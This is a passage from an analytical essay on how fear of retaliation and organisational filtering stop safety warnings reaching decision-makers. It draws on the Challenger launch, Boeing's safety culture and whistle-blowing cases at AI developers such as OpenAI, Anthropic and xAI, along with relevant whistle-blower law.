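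The interviews may understate the fear, because people who are afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to admit that to a visiting panel. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The union surveys could overstate the fear if dissatisfied members were more likely to answer. The panel used mainly qualitative methods and gave no figure for the share of employees who were afraid, so there is no baseline for measuring progress. It recommended that Boeing survey its safety culture regularly.

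Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but that there was "more work to do", according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. In September 2024, in an update to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each to completion. Completing them would not necessarily make employees less afraid. Several of the recommendations should also lead to more recorded reports. Under one, Boeing would log the concerns that employees now raise informally with managers, which would increase the count even if nobody said anything new.

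### Telling more faults from less fear

The most direct way to separate mechanics' willingness to report faults from the number of faults is to look for faults where nobody has complained. Suppose the depot owner notes which depots have sent her a complaint, then inspects 1,000 chosen at random. She finds dangerous brakes at 100 depots. Mechanics had complained at 30 of those, and at nine of the 900 sound depots. They therefore report 30% of real faults and raise a false alarm at 1% of sound depots, a likelihood ratio of 30. The next year, she repeats the inspection and finds that mechanics had complained at 60 of the faulty depots. If 100 depots were faulty again, the mechanics have become more willing to speak, but if 200 were faulty, they are as reluctant as before and more depots have dangerous brakes.

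Random inspections are expensive when faults are rare, and they work only if the inspectors can recognise a fault. A survey avoids that expense by asking a sample of insiders what they have seen, without waiting for volunteers. NASA tried this with a project called NAOMS. According to *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, researchers planned to interview a range of aviation staff to produce statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends. They surveyed airline pilots, but the project effectively ended when NASA passed a web version of the survey to the pilots' union. Frightened people may also lie to an interviewer, as the garment survey in Bangladesh suggests.

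A change that makes speaking safer without affecting the faults being reported, such as a rise in unemployment benefits, can show how much people had been withholding. But the increase in true reports is only a minimum estimate of that amount, as with Chassang and Padró i Miquel's extra random investigations.

An organisation with none of these can at least look at whether people report anonymously. Welch and Penman chart reports by business unit in one organisation, where one unit had 4.3 reports per 100 employees, 81% of them anonymous, and another had 3.1, 39% of them anonymous. The difference in volume could have many explanations, but the difference in anonymity suggests that employees in the first unit are more worried about who will read their reports. A board that can send an investigator to only one unit might reasonably choose that one.

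## Case reports from the Challenger launch and AI developers

Unlike a count of complaints, a detailed case report can show what happened to a particular warning. To do so, it must establish who knew of the danger, who could punish them for mentioning it, who received the warning and what that person did about it. Case reports help show where warnings can stop on their way to decision-makers, but they are poor evidence of how often warnings fail, because nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that managers called off in time. The fullest record concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The record for AI developers is much thinner and rests largely on open letters, company statements and allegations.

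### The engineers' evidence

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. According to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), the company's engineers found in 1981 that gas had burned past an inner ring. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on a task force studying these leaks, warned in a memo of a catastrophe that could cost lives.

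On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a telephone conference that evening between Thiokol's engineers in Utah and managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. The engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had also had the worst leak, which left jet-black grease between the rings. Cold stiffened the rubber, so a ring would take longer to seal its joint. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

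The Marshall managers reasonably objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the damage from the cold flight was much worse. But when they asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't.

The discussion then became a search for proof that the rings would fail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that his company normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that he realised only days later that this time it had been trying to show that it was not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held in the same cold.

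A decision-maker who weighs the harm of a delay against the harm of a disaster needs much less than proof to delay. Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. By Richardson's rule for acting on forecasts, NASA should then delay if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The engineers couldn't say whether the chance was 1% or 50%, but either would have justified waiting under this invented ratio.

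### The managers' reversal

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as its managers stood by their engineers.

Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, said that Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the commission that people had taken such remarks out of context, and that he had been questioning a new launch rule proposed on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering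 hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined three other executives in approving the launch.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Michigan Public reports that the company's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. He cited tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it.

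So the company had more to lose from dissent that night than its engineers did. The commission's account of the evening includes no threat to an engineer's job, and Boisjoly testified that he had his say and that managers had the right to decide. The case is therefore weak evidence that fear of retaliation silences insiders, but better evidence that commercial pressure can change what an organisation's managers pass on.

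The Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* reports that Mason later told the commission the managers had "listened to their reasons more than their intensity". That is sensible when listeners can judge the reasons themselves. Here the data did not settle the question, and the executives regarded Thompson as one of the industry's top experts on rocket seals. His persistence was evidence of how someone who understood the joints better than they did interpreted the data. The number of objectors added less evidence, because the engineers had all studied the same few flights.

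### Silence on the telephone line

When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who had joined the engineers in opposing the launch, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view.

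The engineers failed to speak, but Marshall's managers should have learned little from their silence, having just heard them argue against the launch. Suppose that engineers who still objected had only a one-in-ten chance of contradicting their own vice presidents in front of a customer, and that engineers who had changed their minds would certainly have kept quiet. If the managers had initially put the chance that the engineers had changed their minds at 50%, the silence should have raised that estimate only to 53%.

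Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, was in the room with Reinartz and Mulloy and also argued for a delay, during the break and again after the call. He told them he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry.

### Where the objection stopped

NASA divided responsibility for a launch into four levels, with contractors at Level IV, project managers at Level III, the shuttle programme's manager at Level II and the head of space flight at Level I. The decision-makers who most needed to know about the objection were at the top two levels.

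| Level | Who | Knew of the engineers' objection? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's managers | Yes | Overruled the engineers |
| III | Mulloy and Reinartz | Yes | Accepted the reversal and told neither Level II nor Level I |
| Outside the launch chain | William Lucas, Marshall's director | In part, as a concern that Thiokol had resolved | Did not pass it on |
| II | Arnold Aldrich | No | Let the launch proceed |
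| I | Jesse Moore | No | Let the launch proceed |

Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him early in the evening to warn Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Mulloy argued in his defence that the matter belonged at his own level, that Thiokol had resolved it and that the launch broke no written rule about temperature.

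Even an honest summary of this kind can hide a dispute from senior officials. A launch went ahead only if the contractor ended up supporting it, so they would hear the same "go" whether Thiokol's engineers had agreed from the start or had lost an argument at 11 p.m.

Written records also failed to alert Aldrich and Moore to the O-ring problem. Mulloy had formally made it a constraint on launches in 1985, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row without their knowledge. In December 1985, McDonald wrote a letter suggesting that the problem be taken off a tracking list. He later described this as an effort to reduce paperwork. While the letter was under review at Marshall, staff there mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that, as a result, it did not come up as an open constraint when officials reviewed Challenger's readiness. McDonald's letter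 had helped to hide the danger, although he fought hard against the launch the night before.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that Aldrich and Moore would have gone ahead with the launch if they had known, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said that he wouldn't have. But Thomas testified after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

A different warning did reach Aldrich that morning. Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and its division president told his staff to make clear to NASA that the company thought launching was unsafe. At the meeting, they said only that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe. Aldrich understood this as a small additional risk and went ahead. The commission found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it called Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and criticised NASA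 for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. Aldrich might have responded to the O-ring warning in the same way if it had reached him, although the engineers' original wording was much plainer than Rockwell's.

### What happened to the engineers

Thiokol's engineers suffered for their dissent after the accident, when they described the argument to outsiders. On 10 February, Mulloy told a closed hearing that everyone had concluded there was no problem with the predicted temperatures. McDonald interrupted to say that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Later that month, Boisjoly and Ebeling described the conference anonymously to reporters, although the company had ordered them not to talk.

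In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that company lawyers told the witnesses to answer only yes or no, and that he, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice. A senior executive later rebuked him for giving his memos to the commission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*, Boisjoly and McDonald testified in May that Thiokol had moved them to jobs in which they did not deal directly with NASA. McDonald said the company "just took my people away". A Thiokol vice president replied that the company had changed a lot of duties but demoted nobody. UPI (1986) quotes the commission's chairman, William Rogers, as saying that McDonald appeared to have been "punished for being right".

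This sequence resembles Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, in which managers set separate penalties for internal and public reports. Thiokol's managers let the engineers object at length in private but became hostile when the engineers spoke to people who could embarrass the company.

Outsiders can punish a company for retaliating against dissenters. Michigan Public reports that members of Congress threatened to end Thiokol's work for NASA, after which the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly disputes this, writing that McDonald only got his old job back and did not lead the redesign, while some people who had kept quiet were promoted. Boisjoly had his own grievance, having found the company so hostile that he went on sick leave in July 1986 and did not return. Thiokol also demoted some people who had approved the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton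 Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*.

By then, the explosion had confirmed the engineers' warning, so what they suffered could not make it more credible, but it could still affect whether other engineers spoke up in future. NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up 17 years after Challenger, investigators again blamed organisational barriers that had stifled differences of opinion.

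### OpenAI's exit agreements

Departing OpenAI staff faced a penalty for speaking out that few outsiders knew about. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that people who signed OpenAI's exit agreement promised never to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The practice apparently went back to 2017.

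Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He wrote that the equity he risked losing was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May, OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreements and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed the company to take back equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about this and approved it.

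Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees had a strong reason not to criticise the company, and their agreements with the company forbade them to reveal it. An outsider who didn't know this might have been reassured by how few of them spoke out.

The threat also resembled the one in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model in that OpenAI gave up nothing as long as everyone signed. Unlike the agent in the model, though, OpenAI backed down when somebody refused, presumably because taking the equity publicly would have damaged its reputation.

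Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal because he couldn't know that he would keep the equity. Others could infer from it that he took his worries seriously. But it was not evidence of any particular hidden action, since he wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company and wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

The effect of withdrawing the agreements is unclear. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them, and says five have disclosed that OpenAI released them from the agreements. The rest may be free to speak and have nothing to add, or may not want to draw attention to themselves.

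### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, create anonymous ways to report risks, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company.

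That pattern suggests that current employees feared retaliation, though some may simply have wanted to avoid journalists. Anonymity also made the letter less informative, because readers couldn't judge what an unnamed signatory was in a position to know. The signatories described the pressure on employees to stay quiet, but did not expose specific misconduct. Their description helps readers interpret other employees' silence.

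Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic, a rival developer. Speaking out evidently didn't end their careers. But people with more to lose were probably less likely to sign, as Dyck and colleagues suspected of employees who stayed silent about fraud.

### A policy for concerns about lawful conduct

In its reply to the letter, OpenAI pointed to a hotline on which staff can report concerns anonymously. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024. The hotline's rules now appear in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers safety concerns even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. For example, an employee may report weak safeguards against misuse or gaps in the process for launching a model. This matters because a company may be able to shorten its safety tests lawfully.

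The policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A credible report of misconduct leads to an investigation. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and normally to give an update within 30 days. For a safety report, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee, or decide that the right people are already dealing with it. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

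The compliance team thus decides, as Reinartz did, whether a disagreement should go higher or is already with the right people. A board that hears nothing can't tell whether nobody objected or the compliance team thought the objection was settled. The board could find out by asking for a list of all safety concerns, including settled ones, with each objection in the employee's own words.

OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". As in the example of Ting's engineer, such an exception preserves incentives for good work but can also let a manager disguise revenge as performance management. AIWI adds that the promise may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear whether the reviewers are independent of the company's lawyers and executives. But outsiders can at least read the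 policy. AIWI found that, as of January 2026, no other major AI company had published its whistle-blowing policy in full.

### Twenty-two published cases

AIWI identified more than 70 whistle-blowing cases about AI safety or large technology companies and has published 22 of them, six of which name the whistle-blower. It states that "100% of cases resulted in company impact", but this covers only the six named cases, and "impact" can mean only scrutiny by the public or regulators. AIWI found its cases in news articles and other public sources, so reports that nobody noticed had little chance of being included. The 100% figure is therefore not a success rate for whistle-blowing, just as the 82% in Dyck and colleagues' study is not the risk of punishment.

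In four of the six named cases, the insider first raised the problem inside the company and later took it outside. The collection would rarely include a case in which internal reporting worked, so these cases don't show that it usually fails.

AIWI invited the whistle-blowers to review the case studies but did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Six of the anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Like other complaint counts, these figures can't show whether the two companies have more to report or their employees are more willing to talk to journalists.

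Two of the allegations would matter to insiders' safety if true. xAI's safety organisation allegedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, and OpenAI allegedly built a tool that used internal messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

A hotline that hides names gives little protection to someone reporting on the work of her own three-person team. Her manager would have a one-in-three chance of identifying her by guessing at random, and he may remember who objected at a recent meeting. The garbling that protected garment workers in Bangladesh suits yes-or-no questions put to many people, but is much less suitable for a detailed account of one experiment. A board could give members of small teams plausible deniability by having someone interview every team before every major launch, whether or not anyone had complained.

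### Speech that may cost little

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Signing probably involved little risk, since each person was less conspicuous among so many names, and OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules.

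A signature that requires little sacrifice may come from somebody who agrees only mildly, so 1,300 of them are weaker evidence than 1,300 that required a lot. They can still be informative. Ekmekci and Lauermann found that sacrifice by the people who speak adds nothing when they and the person who decides want similar standards of proof. Silence is also easier to interpret when signing carries little risk, because an employee who saw the letter and didn't sign is more likely to have disagreed with it than to have feared for her job. The letter is evidence of what employees want, but it reveals nothing that a company has hidden.

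Jacob Coxon went further in September, resigning from Anthropic and accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they trusted their rivals even less. Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making systems far more capable than people behave as intended. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that senior employees were the most worried.

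Resigning can be expensive for an employee with unvested shares, especially when the company is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was, so a resignation is some evidence of sincerity. Anyone who had thought talk of extinction was marketing had reason to reconsider when one researcher resigned over it and two others confirmed the belief under their own names. But the three are not independent witnesses to the size of the danger, since they worked at the same company and had probably heard the same arguments.

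Hubinger and Marks felt able to post, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates this kind of opinion, at least from team leaders. Their posts are weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a junior employee who revealed that the company had concealed a failed safety test.

### A dismissal before a presentation

A lawsuit against xAI alleges a much heavier penalty, dismissal. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leadership a presentation on safety issues. Developments Today's *A whistleblower-style case is putting internal AI safety culture under a spotlight*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds his claim that xAI's founder, Elon Musk,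 expected proper safety testing but other leaders came to see it as a hindrance. The companies involved did not immediately comment, and no court had tested the claims when the report appeared.

If Kim is right, firing him punished an insider for dissenting and also kept his warning from people higher up, just as warnings stopped at Level III before the Challenger launch. But he has a financial interest in the case, and he may have been dismissed for another reason. A court could check whether Kim's written complaints came before any criticism of his work and whether the people who dismissed him knew about the presentation.

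### The law and the choice of listener

Legal protection for employees of AI developers depends partly on whom they report their concerns to. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and AIWI notes that it includes protections for whistle-blowers. OpenAI tells its staff that they may use the state attorney general's hotline to report breaches of the act or potentially catastrophic safety issues. Those safety issues could include dangers that don't involve breaking any law.

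The European Union's main whistleblower law is Directive 2019/1937. According to OpenAI's summary for its staff, it protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current ones. They can report a potential breach of EU law to a national or EU authority. The law protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances. They may qualify if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence.

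U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would ban retaliation for good-faith reports about AI risks and prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports. Employees could take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration and receive double back pay. According to AIWI's 2026 account, the bill was still before Congress.

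Both the bill and OpenAI's policy protect reports made in good faith. This standard resembles the easier one in Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's first experiment, which led to more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. Requiring proof of wrongdoing might prevent some fraudulent reports, but it would exclude many AI safety concerns. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing is making a judgement about risk, as Boisjoly was, and may be unable to prove it before the launch.

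The board, the regulator and the public also receive different information. A board can see technical details and stop a launch, but it may depend on managers to tell it that anyone objected. A regulator can hear directly from the insider, but may have no power to act on dangerous conduct that breaks no rule. The public usually gets the least detail. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, so an insider's public warning may be vague even if she has strong evidence. Kokotajlo gave up what he thought was most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made when he joined.
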